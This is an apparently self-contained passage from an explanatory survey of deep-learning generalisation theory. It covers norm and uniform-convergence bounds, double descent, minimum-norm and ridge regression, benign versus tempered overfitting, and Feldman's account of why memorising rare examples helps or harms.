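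The final network can be wrong only if at least one of these mistakes or disagreements occurs, so its true risk is at most the sum of their probabilities. For the network ResNet-50, the three measured rates were 5.7, 1.8 and 1.2 per cent. With allowances for sampling error, the bound was 12.4 per cent, compared with a test error of 4.3 per cent.

This guarantee comes from held-out data, so it does not support uniform convergence as an explanation of the networks' success. It is also weaker than the guarantee an ordinary test would give. Göring's team used the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without their labels. With the labels, Hoeffding's inequality would have given a bound of about 5.7 per cent.

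The bound explains more about why a network generalises. Göring and colleagues trained networks on photographs of house numbers with a penalty that pushed images of the same digit apart in the hidden layers. Training accuracy stayed near 100 per cent, but test accuracy fell towards the 10 per cent expected from guessing. This suggests that grouping similar images together matters for generalisation, but it does not explain why SGD produces such groupings.

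Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture independent generalization bounds for overparametrized deep ReLU networks*, proved a bound that does not depend on the number of weights or the VC dimension. On MNIST it agreed with the true test error to within 22 per cent on average. But they constructed the weights directly instead of training them by gradient descent, and the construction works only if there are no more training examples than coordinates in each input, which for MNIST means at most 784 of the 60,000 training images.

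*Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) still uses a bound that covers every network within a distance r of its starting weights. The bound's main term is proportional to r/(τ√n), where τ is the size of the weight change the network can tolerate. On MNIST, Nagarajan and Kolter found that r grew at least as fast as n^0.4. Even if τ stayed constant, this term would fall no faster than n^(−0.1), so ten times as much data would reduce it by at most about a fifth.

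*A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) starts from the failure of bounds over a fixed class. It credits Nagarajan and Kolter with proving that such bounds must be vacuous in deep learning because any fixed class contains models that memorise random noise. Their theorem actually covers only particular constructed problems, but its result is more surprising than the survey suggests, because the bound failed even for a class that contained only good classifiers.

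### Is the programme dead?

In April 2026, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the random-label experiments had arguably killed the classical approach. Its author used "deep learning theory" to mean the attempt to extend statistical learning theory to networks trained by SGD and derive bounds that explain their behaviour in practice. One commenter objected that VC dimension was already largely defunct and that newer theories of very wide networks have their own accounts of generalisation. The author replied that theory deserves more investment, but that classical approaches were unlikely to work.

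The same author partly retracted this pessimism within days, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The author had become more optimistic about a different kind of theory, the study of very wide networks, which has produced a practical method for transferring training settings from small networks to large ones. But the author still called the results of Zhang and of Nagarajan "genuinely damning" for uniform convergence and older PAC-Bayes approaches.

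The norm bounds from 2017 fail as explanations of ordinary training, since they can grow while the error falls. This does not rule out explanations based on uniform convergence in general. The impossibility theorem covers two-sided bounds on constructed problems, and the result for interpolating linear models shows that a bound over a class can be almost exact. Ebtekar and colleagues review negative and positive findings and conclude that whether such explanations apply to practical networks "remains unclear after much investigation".

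They also show that even a tight bound would leave part of the networks' success unexplained. Adding the same fixed function to every function in a class does not change its Rademacher complexity, because the added function's correlation with the coin flips averages to zero. The bound therefore gives no reason to prefer weights near zero to weights near any other fixed point.

A similar result holds for VC dimension. Suppose the newcomer takes the softness thresholds and, before tasting anything, reverses their predictions for an arbitrary half of all possible papayas. The new class still has VC dimension 1, so training error is just as reliable a guide to true error, but every rule in the class may be useless for choosing papayas. A bound on the gap between training and true error cannot explain why networks with small weights fit real photographs so well, because the fit also depends on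 the photographs.

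## Why can test error fall again once a model fits its data perfectly?

A bound on the generalisation gap gives little information about how test error changes as a model grows. In 2014 Neyshabur's team measured test error and found that it kept falling after training error reached zero. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that test error first traced the textbook U as they added parameters. It peaked at the *interpolation threshold*, where the model can only just fit the training data, and then fell again, typically below the bottom of the U. They named this pattern *double descent*, though *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites precursors from as early as 1989.

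One of their examples used random features, a network in which only the last layer is trained. With 10,000 MNIST images, test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the classifier was no better than guessing. The error then fell as they added features, and was lowest in the limiting case of infinitely many features. A network with both layers trained behaved similarly. With 4,000 images and ten outputs for each, it had 40,000 numbers to fit, and the threshold for fitting them perfectly came at about 40,000 weights, or roughly 50 hidden units.

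Belkin and colleagues attributed the second descent in test error to smoothness. Beyond the threshold, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and in the random-feature experiments the researchers always chose the shortest. A larger model has more weight vectors that fit perfectly, so the shortest of them tends to be shorter. In an example with ten data points on a line, going from 40 random features to 4,000 reduced the rescaled length of the weight vector from about 695 to 159, and the fitted curve became smoother.

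They also estimated that interpolating ImageNet might take a billion weights, more than many networks had, and concluded that the ordinary U-curve described such cases better. That estimate looks too high for classification, which only requires the right class to score highest. In the random-label experiments, Inception V3 had fitted 95 per cent of the ImageNet labels with far fewer weights.

### Size, training time and sample size

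In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the same pattern in modern networks. They trained versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, at many widths on CIFAR-10 with 15 per cent of the labels replaced by wrong ones. They trained each network for 4,000 *epochs*, or passes through the training set. Test error peaked at the widths that could barely fit the training set. Data augmentation and extra label noise, which make the training set harder to fit, each moved the peak towards larger networks.

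Training time had a similar effect. In a large network, test error fell, rose as the network came close to fitting the noisy labels, and then fell again, in some runs to below its first minimum. In a medium-sized network that only just fit the data by the end of training, test error followed the ordinary U-shaped curve, so stopping early was best. The smallest networks never came near a perfect fit, and their test error kept falling.

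More training data can also raise test error. A larger training set lowers the error curve overall, but it also takes a larger model to fit, so the peak moves to the right. A model just past the peak for a small training set may therefore be at the peak for a larger one. Nakkiran and colleagues trained Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to translate German into English. At some model sizes, training on 18,000 samples gave a higher test loss than training on 4,000.

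To describe all these cases together, "Deep Double Descent" (Nakkiran et al., 2019) defines the *effective model complexity* of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which its average training error stays below a small ε (0.1 in the paper). Training longer or widening the network raises this number. The paper's hypothesis is that making a procedure more complex reduces test error when this number is well below or well above the sample size, but may increase test error when the two are close. The paper calls the hypothesis informal because it does not specify how close they must be. The hypothesis also does not predict whether test error will rise in that region or just level off.

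The amount of label noise often decided which of these happened:

| Task | Network | Labels replaced (%) | Peak as size grows | Peak as training continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 0 | no | no |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 10 or 20 | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 0 | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 10 or 20 | yes | yes |
| German to English | Transformer | 0 | yes | no |

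Nakkiran and colleagues treat label noise as a stand-in for anything in the labels that the model cannot capture, and do not think that randomness itself is the cause. Suppose a fixed but very complicated rule had changed the labels. A perfect predictor could undo the rule, so the labels would contain no noise in the strict sense. A network unable to learn the rule would still have to memorise its effects.

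### The minimum-norm solution

Researchers can calculate the peak exactly in linear regression, though they don't fully understand it in deep networks. A linear model with p features predicts w₁x₁ + … + wₚxₚ. With fewer features than examples, a single weight vector normally gives the lowest squared error on the training data. With more features than examples, infinitely many vectors fit the data perfectly. The *minimum-norm solution* is the one with the smallest w₁² + … + wₚ².

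Suppose the training set is a single example with features (1, 2) and label 5. The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit it, with squared lengths of 25, 10 and 5. The last of these is the minimum-norm solution. In general, if the rows of a matrix X are the training examples and y lists their labels, the solution is

ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y,

provided that no example is a combination of the others. Gradient descent started from zero weights also ends there.

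Test error peaks when a model has just as many features as training examples, and a case with one example shows why. Suppose the example's label is too high by 1. If the model has one feature, with a value of 0.1 for this example, the weight must be off by 10 to fit the label, and the prediction for a new example with a feature value of 1 is then also off by 10. If the model instead has 100 features, each equal to +1 or −1 at random, the minimum-norm solution fits the label by moving each weight by only 0.01. On a new example, these changes mostly cancel, leaving an error of about √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. More training examples would also help the one-feature model, because their errors would partly average out.

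The result depends on how one scales the features. In the blog post *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* (2019), Nakkiran and colleagues fitted a degree-1,000 polynomial to noisy points from a cubic curve, and it followed the cubic closely. A commenter pointed out that their features, the terms that make up the polynomial, get smaller as the degree rises. High-degree terms therefore need large weights, so the minimum-norm solution makes little use of them. When the commenter rescaled the features to equal size, the polynomial overfitted badly. Nakkiran and colleagues confirmed this, but noted that the new fit was still fairly smooth apart from narrow spikes, whereas the degree-20 fit was wrong over a wider range.

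### The size of the peak

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, worked out the error when the numbers of features and examples are both large. In their simplest case the features are unstructured, meaning they are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance σ². The true weights have squared length r², and γ is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples.

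The error has two parts. *Variance* measures how much the prediction changes with the noise in the training labels. *Bias* is the difference between the average prediction and the truth, and it enters the error squared. The expected squared error above the unavoidable σ² is

σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1, and r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

With σ² = 1 and r² = 5, this gives:

| Parameters per example (γ) | Noise term | Bias term | Sum |
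|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 0.45 | 10.45 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 4.5 | 4.61 |

The noise term grows without limit as γ approaches 1 from either side. It is the same with ten parameters per example as with a tenth of a parameter per example. The bias term appears above the threshold because n examples only give information about n directions in the space of weights. The minimum-norm solution has no component in any other direction, so with p unstructured features it captures on average only a fraction n/p = 1/γ of the true weights' squared length.

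Above the threshold, test error falls again, but only to 3.47, at γ = 1.8. It then climbs towards 5, the error of a model that always predicts zero. A small model does far better because, in this set-up, it already contains every feature that matters.

The second descent can go below the first minimum only if the extra features add information about the labels. Hastie and colleagues also studied labels that depend on features missing from the model. The missing part of the signal acts as additional noise, and each new feature removes some of it. In one version, a fraction (1 + γ)⁻ᵃ of the signal is still missing at γ parameters per example. If a = 1.5, 35 per cent is missing at the threshold, and with σ² and r² as before, the lowest error is 4.93 below the threshold and 4.33 above it. If a = 5, only 3 per cent is missing at the threshold, and the smaller model does better, with a lowest error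 of 2.22 below the threshold and 3.52 above it.

Large models do best when every feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden quantities, as when hundreds of unreliable gauges all respond to a fruit's ripeness. Each additional gauge helps to average out the others' errors. In this case, Hastie and colleagues found that test error keeps falling as one adds features, which also often happens in neural networks. They acknowledge that the formal link to networks holds only when training barely changes the weights. Networks normally learn their features, while the models they studied take the features as given.

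### Tuned regularisation removes the peak

The formulas so far assume no regularisation. *Ridge regression* adds the weight-decay penalty, λ(w₁² + … + wₚ²), to the squared error. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved that with unstructured Gaussian features and the best choice of λ, more data never increases the expected error. They also proved that, under the same conditions, enlarging the model by using more random combinations of the original features never increases the expected error.

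One of their examples has 500 features, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, for which the best λ is 125 at every sample size. The table compares the errors above σ², using large-sample approximations:

| Training examples | No regularisation | Tuned ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 450 | 2.35 | 0.43 |
| 550 | 2.50 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Without regularisation, increasing the number of training examples from 250 to 450 triples the error. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this effect, which is the linear counterpart of the translation result. With tuned ridge regression, the error falls with each increase in the number of examples.

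In practice one has to estimate the best λ, but Hastie and colleagues showed that cross-validation does this almost perfectly in large samples. The guarantee does not hold for every distribution. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues constructed one, with noise that varies from input to input, on which more data increases test error even with the best λ. In their experiments with convolutional networks, tuned weight decay removed the peak. An arbitrary amount may not, since one of the 2019 experiments used weight decay and still had a peak.

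Early stopping usually removes the peak too, because it ends training before the network fits the noise. In 2019, Nakkiran's team found one exception, a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100 without added noise. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that such standard practices may explain why the peak is generally absent from studies of how language and image models improve with size. The paper treats this absence as evidence against the practical relevance of double descent.

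The peak therefore largely results from regularising too little. In the cases covered by the 2020 theorem, removing the peak also removes the rising arm of the U-curve, and a larger model is always at least as good as a smaller one.

### Counting effective parameters

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) argues that some double descent curves appear because the quantity on the horizontal axis changes partway along. Belkin's team had reported a double descent curve for decision trees, which predict by sorting examples into groups called leaves. The team first added leaves to a single tree and, when it could grow no further, averaged more and more full-grown trees. Both steps add parameters, but averaging trees smooths the predictions. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately and found no second descent in either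 case. They could move or remove the peak by switching from leaves to trees earlier. They found the same for boosting, which builds trees in sequence to correct earlier errors.

A similar switch occurs in linear regression. Up to the threshold, each new feature adds a weight to fit. Curth and colleagues showed that beyond it, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to condensing all p features into n summary features without using the labels, then fitting n weights. Further features improve the summaries, but the number of fitted weights stays at n. By alternating between adding summaries and improving them, the researchers produced test-error curves with several peaks.

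They proposed a different measure of size. All these methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, s₁(x)y₁ + … + sₙ(x)yₙ. The number of *effective parameters* is

n × the average of s₁(x)² + … + sₙ(x)² over a chosen set of inputs.

Averaging the five nearest neighbours among 100 examples, for instance, gives each neighbour a weight of 1/5. The squared weights add up to 1/5, and multiplying by the 100 examples gives 20 effective parameters. An interpolating linear model trained on n examples uses n effective parameters on its training inputs, where each prediction copies one label, but it may use far fewer on new inputs. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the number of effective parameters used on new inputs, the curves for trees, boosting and random features on MNIST all became U-shaped.

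For unstructured features, the noise term in the first regression table is exactly σ² times the number of effective parameters per example. With 1,000 examples, a model with 1,100 raw parameters has about 10,000 effective ones, and a model with 10,000 raw parameters has only 111. The measure is therefore useful for diagnosing what goes wrong at the peak, and it can be computed without test labels. But it also makes the U less surprising, because the horizontal axis largely measures one component of the error on the vertical axis. Someone choosing a model still chooses the raw number of parameters, and the raw curve shows how that choice affects test error. Curth and colleagues did not study deep networks, which they left for future work.

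### New labels at the same inputs

*Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (Curth, 2024) traces part of the conflict to the kind of error that statisticians traditionally studied. Much of the older literature assumes *fixed inputs*, which means that the newcomer's next papayas would have the same colours and softnesses as the first batch, and only the noise in their taste would be new. Machine learning assumes *random inputs*, so the next papayas' colour, softness and taste would all be new.

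With fixed inputs, a simple identity connects training error to error on new labels. In *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi writes it as

error on new labels − training error = (2/n) · [Cov(ε₁, f(x₁)) + … + Cov(εₙ, f(xₙ))],

where both errors are expected values, εᵢ is the noise in training label i, and f(xᵢ) is the fitted model's prediction there. The right-hand side is the *optimism* of the training error. A covariance is large if the prediction follows the noise in its own label. For linear regression with p features and no more features than examples, the covariances add up to pσ², so the optimism is 2σ²p/n and grows steadily with the number of features.

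For an interpolating model, each covariance is σ² and the training error is zero, so its error is 2σ², as before, however many parameters it has. With fixed inputs, the error curve is therefore flat beyond the threshold, and a second descent is impossible. Curth confirmed this in a simulated regression with 100 examples. The error showed double descent on new inputs, but on the original inputs it followed a U-shaped curve up to the threshold and stayed constant beyond it.

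Error at the old inputs can differ greatly from error at new ones. With σ² = 1 and 0.9 parameters per example, the expected error in the unstructured case is 1.9 at the old inputs and 10 at new ones. Above the threshold, error can be lower at new inputs than at old ones, since a model may copy the noise at its training inputs and predict smoothly between them.

This explains the intuition in statistics textbooks better than it explains learning theory. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's bounds always concerned new draws from the data distribution, yet people used them to justify the same U-curve. Curth also warns that inputs do recur in practice. If the newcomer records only whether a papaya is soft or hard and green or brown, every new papaya matches one of four descriptions, and copying the taste of one earlier papaya with the same description is a bad way to predict its taste.

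### Do bias and variance have to trade off?

Textbooks usually explain the U-curve by saying that a more complex model has less bias but more variance. In *Overfitting to theories of overfitting* (2025), Recht objects that this does not follow from the mathematics. Under squared loss, the expected error always splits into noise, squared bias and variance, but one term need not rise when another falls.

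In Hastie and colleagues' formulas for unstructured features, bias is zero and variance rises as parameters are added, up to the threshold where the model fits its data perfectly. Above that threshold, extra parameters increase bias and reduce variance, the opposite of the textbook pattern. Hastie and colleagues note that both can fall when new features supply missing information.

Curth found an exception to the trade-off between bias and variance in a much older method, nearest neighbours. The most flexible version uses a single neighbour. With fixed inputs, where the test inputs are the same as the training inputs, it has no bias because the nearest example is the input itself. A new papaya of softness 0.50 has no such match. If its closest neighbours have softnesses of 0.56 and 0.43, using only the nearer one means predicting for 0.56 instead of 0.50, whereas the average softness of the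 two is 0.495. In Curth's simulation with 100 examples and five features, simplifying the model by going from one neighbour towards ten reduced both bias and variance, without any interpolation of the kind found in large networks.

*A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (Neal, Mittal and colleagues, 2018) suggested that there may be no trade-off between bias and variance as networks get wider, since test error keeps falling. But *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) cautions that falling test error alone is not enough to show this, because bias may be shrinking faster than variance is rising. Researchers therefore have to train the same network many times and measure bias and variance separately.

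## When does fitting noise do no harm?

Suppose the newcomer predicts that each papaya will taste like the most similar one already eaten. This method, called *one-nearest-neighbour*, fits every training label, including the misleading ones. Even so, Cover and Hart showed in 1967 that with enough data, and under mild smoothness conditions, its error is at most twice that of the Bayes-optimal predictor. Shalizi recalls this result in *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data*.

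In a large sample, the nearest neighbour is so close to the new papaya that both have practically the same probability η of being tasty. The prediction is wrong if exactly one of the two is tasty, which has probability 2η(1 − η). This is at most twice the smaller of η and 1 − η, the Bayes-optimal error at that point, which explains the factor of two. On the invented island, η is 0.9 or 0.1 everywhere, so the error approaches 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, compared with an optimum of 0.10.

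More data will not reduce the 0.18. As the sample grows, each misleading label spoils predictions in a smaller neighbourhood, but there are more such labels, and together they still spoil predictions in about a tenth of the square. Averaging over a number of neighbours that grows slowly with the sample would fix this, but the model would then no longer interpolate.

Some methods both interpolate and approach the optimum. One averages all the training labels with weights such as 1/distance², which become infinite at distance zero, so the prediction at a training papaya is that papaya's own label. A short distance away, the many other papayas outweigh it. The fitted function therefore follows the true pattern, with a narrow spike at each misleading example. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, describe such methods as fitting the target globally and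 the noise only locally.

### Hiding noise in unimportant directions

Linear regression can produce similar spikes if it has enough unimportant features. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this makes the minimum-norm solution nearly optimal despite noisy labels. First rotate the features so that they are uncorrelated, and list their variances from largest to smallest as λ₁, λ₂, and so on. (These are the eigenvalues of the feature covariance, also called its *spectrum*.) After setting aside the k largest, two *effective ranks* describe the rest:

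rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁,

Rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …).

Both r₀ and R₀ count the remaining features but give less weight to those with small variances. For four features of equal variance, both equal 4. If the variances are instead 4, 2, 1 and 1, then r₀ is 2 and R₀ is about 2.9.

Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least a certain constant times n, and write R* for the value of Rₖ there. Provided k* is well below n, the noise in the labels raises the expected squared error, up to constant factors, by

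σ² · (k*/n + n/R*).

The term k*/n is the usual error from estimating k* important weights from n examples. The term n/R* is the error from fitting the remaining noise with the unimportant features. Bartlett and colleagues call a sequence of spectra benign if k*/n, n/R* and r₀/n all tend to zero. The condition on r₀/n ensures that the model also learns the signal.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 training examples, ten useful features of variance 1, and 100,000 junk features of variance 0.0001. Then r₀ is only 20, but setting aside the ten useful features raises the effective rank to 100,000. So k* is 10, R* is 100,000, and fitting the noise adds about (0.01 + 0.01)σ², or 2 per cent of σ², to the expected test error.

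Fitting the noise does little harm here because the examples' junk features form nearly perpendicular vectors, each of squared length about 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10. To fit an error of 1 in one label, the model adds a tenth of that example's junk vector to its weights. This changes the prediction for that example by 1, but for a new example by only about 0.003. The adjustments for all 1,000 labels mostly cancel on a new example, leaving an error of about √1,000 × 0.003 = 0.1, or a squared error of 0.01, which is n/R*.

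With only 5,000 junk features and the same total variance, the vectors would be further from perpendicular and n/R* would be 0.2. Junk features with too much variance cause a different problem, because the model uses them to fit the signal as well as the noise. They act roughly like a ridge penalty λ equal to their total variance T, so the model learns a fraction n/(n + T) of each useful weight. In the example, T is 10 and the fraction is 99 per cent. If each junk feature had variance 0.1, T would be 10,000 and the fraction would be only 9 per cent.

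Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, found the same balance in a small regression experiment. They gave each example one useful input and a set of random inputs, and trained the model until it fitted the noisy labels. When the random inputs had a standard deviation of 0.0001, the model learned the true curve, with sharp spikes at the training points. At 0.001, it relied on the random inputs and learned the curve only partly. With no random inputs, it had to bend the curve through every noisy label, and it predicted very badly.

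Among spectra that are infinite and stay fixed as the sample grows, few are benign. Bartlett and colleagues showed that variances proportional to 1/(k·lnᵝ(k + 1)) are benign for β > 1, but that variances falling as k^(−α) are not benign for any α > 1. Many more spectra are benign if the number of features is finite but grows faster than the sample. For example, adding a little independent noise to each of a very large number of features makes a rapidly falling spectrum benign.

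The theorem does not cover deep networks. It assumes that the features are linear combinations of independent random variables, and Bartlett and colleagues note that this assumption fails even for extremely wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar and colleagues classify methods by what happens to the expected error as the sample grows while the data distribution stays fixed. Overfitting is *benign* if the error approaches the optimum, *tempered* if it settles above the optimum, and *catastrophic* if it grows without limit or, in classification, approaches that of random guessing. One-nearest-neighbour's overfitting is tempered, and they argue that the same is true of many interpolating methods used in practice, including ordinary neural networks.

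Kernel regression without regularisation is a minimum-norm fit on possibly infinitely many features, so it also has a list of variances. This list, called the spectrum, determines whether fitting noise does harm.

| Outcome | Limit of the squared error | Variances, without regularisation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | σ² | 1/(i·lnᵅ i), with α > 1 | kernel regression with a ridge penalty; networks stopped early |
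| Tempered | ασ² | i^(−α), with α > 1 | Laplace kernel; one-nearest-neighbour; networks trained to interpolation |
| Catastrophic | infinite | i^(−ln i), or falling faster | Gaussian kernel; models at the peak of double descent |

Mallinar and colleagues started from an approximate formula that other researchers had derived with methods from statistical physics. Let Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) be the share of direction i that the model learns, with κ chosen so that the shares add up to n. For large samples, the error is then about

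σ² · n / (n − (L₁² + L₂² + …)).

If the model learned n directions completely and ignored the others, the squares would also add up to n and the error would be infinite. If it learned a small part of each of very many directions, the squares would add up to much less than n and the error would be close to σ². In the example with 100,000 junk features, the squares add up to about 20, so the error is about 1.02σ², matching the 2 per cent above. For variances of i^(−α), they add up to (1 − 1/α)n, so the error is ασ².

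The *Laplace kernel*, under which similarity falls exponentially with distance, has α = 1 + 1/d for data on a d-dimensional surface. Its limiting error is therefore 1.5σ² for papayas with two features but 1.02σ² if d is 50, so tempered overfitting can be almost harmless in high dimensions. The variances of the smoother *Gaussian kernel* fall too quickly to leave many weak directions that can absorb noise.

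Mallinar and colleagues trained deep networks to interpolation on larger and larger samples with some labels flipped. On CIFAR-10 images sorted into animals and vehicles, the harm from the flipped labels did not disappear as the sample grew. Even when the correct answer was the same for every input, a small network trained with a few wrong labels could not learn to give that answer everywhere. In classification, each extra percentage point of flipped labels eventually added about one point of error on clean test labels. One-nearest-neighbour behaves the same way, since the label it copies is wrong as often as the training labels are.

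Networks trained to tell the house numbers 0 and 1 apart approached zero error despite the flipped labels if training stopped early, at the best moment. In a regression experiment, test error came close to the optimum, then rose as soon as training error fell below the noise level. The evidence on networks is purely experimental and comes from moderately sized datasets, but it suggests that networks predict well despite fitting noise and would often predict better without fitting it.

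This doesn't contradict the theorems on benign overfitting, most of which assume more dimensions than training examples. Mallinar and colleagues instead fixed the dimension and increased the number of training examples.

### Results for other training methods

The noise in the linear example did little harm because the minimum-norm solution spread it over all the junk features. Su, Li and Liu (2026), in *When Does ℓ2-Boosting Overfit Benignly?*, studied a form of boosting that concentrates the noise instead. At each step, the algorithm slightly increases the weight of the feature most correlated with the remaining error. It ends at the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which uses at most n features. When the features are unstructured and the labels are pure noise, the harm falls only as σ²/ln(p/n), whereas for the minimum-norm solution it falls as σ²n/p. Increasing the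 number of features per example, p/n, from 100 to 10,000 therefore halves the harm from boosting but reduces the harm from the minimum-norm solution a hundredfold.

Su and colleagues assume Gaussian features and a fixed collection of simple predictors, whereas boosting in practice builds new trees as it goes. The Gaussian assumption may matter a good deal, because *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that for fits with the smallest sum of absolute weights, overfitting can be benign on one kind of data but not on another.

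Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026), in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, compared ordinary gradient descent with spectral gradient descent, an idealised version of Muon, a popular optimiser for large networks. Muon treats the weights as a matrix and makes each update equally strong in every direction it uses. In their model, each input is a matrix containing a signal shared by its class and a "shortcut" unique to that example, which helps only with memorising. They trained on 100 examples and flipped each label with probability 0.45. Both methods fitted every training label, including the flipped ones, after one step. When the shortcuts all shared a direction, the spectral method eventually predicted almost perfectly and gradient descent did little better than chance. When the shortcuts pointed in different directions, gradient descent did much better. The spectral method could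 predict well after one step, but further training made its predictions worse. Whether memorising noise does harm can therefore depend on how well the optimiser suits the data.

Braun and colleagues also cite proofs of benign overfitting for neural networks trained by gradient descent and for attention, which Transformers use to combine information from different parts of their input. Much of this work assumes that each input is a class signal plus random noise, which is far simpler than photographs or text. According to Mallinar and colleagues, one well-known result for two-layer networks also requires the number of examples to be at most on the order of the input dimension. CIFAR-10 has about 16 training images per input dimension.

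Even without label noise, the lowest training error may not be a sensible target, because a model that fits the training data perfectly can have a higher test error than one that doesn't. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) gives an example with one useful feature of variance 100 and 50,000 junk features of variance 1. With 500 training examples, the minimum-norm solution learns only half of the useful weight, because the junk features account for the other half of each training label. Its test error is 0.2525, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. Doubling all the weights would cut the test error to 0.01, but every training prediction would then be 2 instead of 1. One pass of SGD with a large step size reaches such solutions. The training set is artificial, with exactly perpendicular junk vectors.

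### When memorising rare examples is necessary

The theorems on benign overfitting do not explain why the best image classifiers fit even their outliers, because in the problems these theorems cover, some method that does not interpolate predicts at least as well. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) suggests that the best classifiers fit outliers because many kinds of example are so rare that the training set contains only one of each.

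Suppose the newcomer has eaten a single papaya with red spots, and it was horrible. Red-spotted papayas may be an uncommon variety that will turn up again, or this one may have been a freak, and one example is not enough to tell which. Remembering it prevents future mistakes if it was a variety and does almost no harm if it was a freak, so the best policy is to remember both.

Feldman defines how much an algorithm memorises the label of example i as

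P(model predicts yᵢ at xᵢ, trained with example i) − P(model predicts yᵢ at xᵢ, trained without it).

On average, memorisation equals the expected generalisation gap, so a network that fits its training set perfectly and misclassifies 14 per cent of new images has an average memorisation of about 0.14.

In Feldman's simplest model, inputs belong to distinct types, and nobody knows in advance how common each type is. An algorithm's expected error then exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least

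τ · (expected number of examples seen only once that the model gets wrong),

where τ is the expected frequency of a type that has appeared exactly once. Feldman works this out for 50,000 examples of 50,000 types, with the i-th most common type having frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17 per cent of the examples are then the only one of their type, and τ is about 0.47/n. With ten classes, guessing the labels of those examples would get nine tenths of them wrong and cost about 0.9 × 0.17 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points. The lowest achievable error is about 15 per cent.

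Feldman's argument assumes that the label of a rare type is hard to infer from the other types, and that memorising one example improves predictions for others of its type. The second assumption separates his account from the picture of narrow spikes, in which memorising an example neither harms nor improves predictions because the spike is too narrow to affect any new papaya. The argument extends to some wrong labels, as long as the observed label of a rare example is still the most likely to be right. If the sample contains many similar examples, a learner can detect a wrong label by comparing it with theirs, and memorising it can make predictions worse.

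Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. Retraining with one example left out at a time would have taken millions of runs, so they trained 2,000 ImageNet networks on random subsets containing 70 per cent of the images. For each image, they compared the networks trained on it with those that were not. About 32 per cent of the training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing these images from the training set lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, whereas removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6 points.

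They also looked for memorised images that each raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 points. They found 1,641 such pairs, usually of visibly similar pictures, involving 2.92 per cent of the test images. Most of those test images depended on a single training image, as the theory predicts. If each test image gained only 15 points, the pairs would account for about 0.4 points of overall accuracy. The effect is real, but these figures alone do not show that it is large. Removing an image also removes everything else the network could have learned from it, so the 3.4 points do not measure the value of memorising labels alone.

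Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested what happens when memorisation is suppressed. They gave every training image an additional random label and trained an added layer to predict it from the network's last hidden layer. The added layer predicted the random label correctly for about 70 per cent of ImageNet images, although the rest of the network had trained only on the true labels. They then penalised the network for making these predictions possible. On ImageNet, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5 per cent. On CIFAR-100, which has fewer images per class, even a weak penalty lowered test accuracy. Becker and colleagues suggest that memorisation helps when the training set covers the data too sparsely, which fits Feldman's argument. The ImageNet result shows that ordinary training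 can also memorise too much.

### When memorising exceptions does harm

Memorising exceptions can also keep a model from learning a better rule. Suppose 90 per cent of cows in a training set stand on grass and 90 per cent of camels on sand. A network may first learn to classify images by their background. To fit the remaining images, it must either learn to recognise the animals or memorise those images by their incidental details. In a simplified linear version of this problem, Bayat and colleagues proved that without incidental details the model learns to recognise the animals and classifies new images correctly. With enough incidental details, it fits the training set perfectly but classifies practically every new image by its background.

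Bayat and colleagues tested on images in which the background no longer predicted the animal, and on those this model is right only half the time. Even on new images from the training distribution, it would be wrong about 10 per cent of the time, although a model could classify them almost perfectly from the animals themselves.

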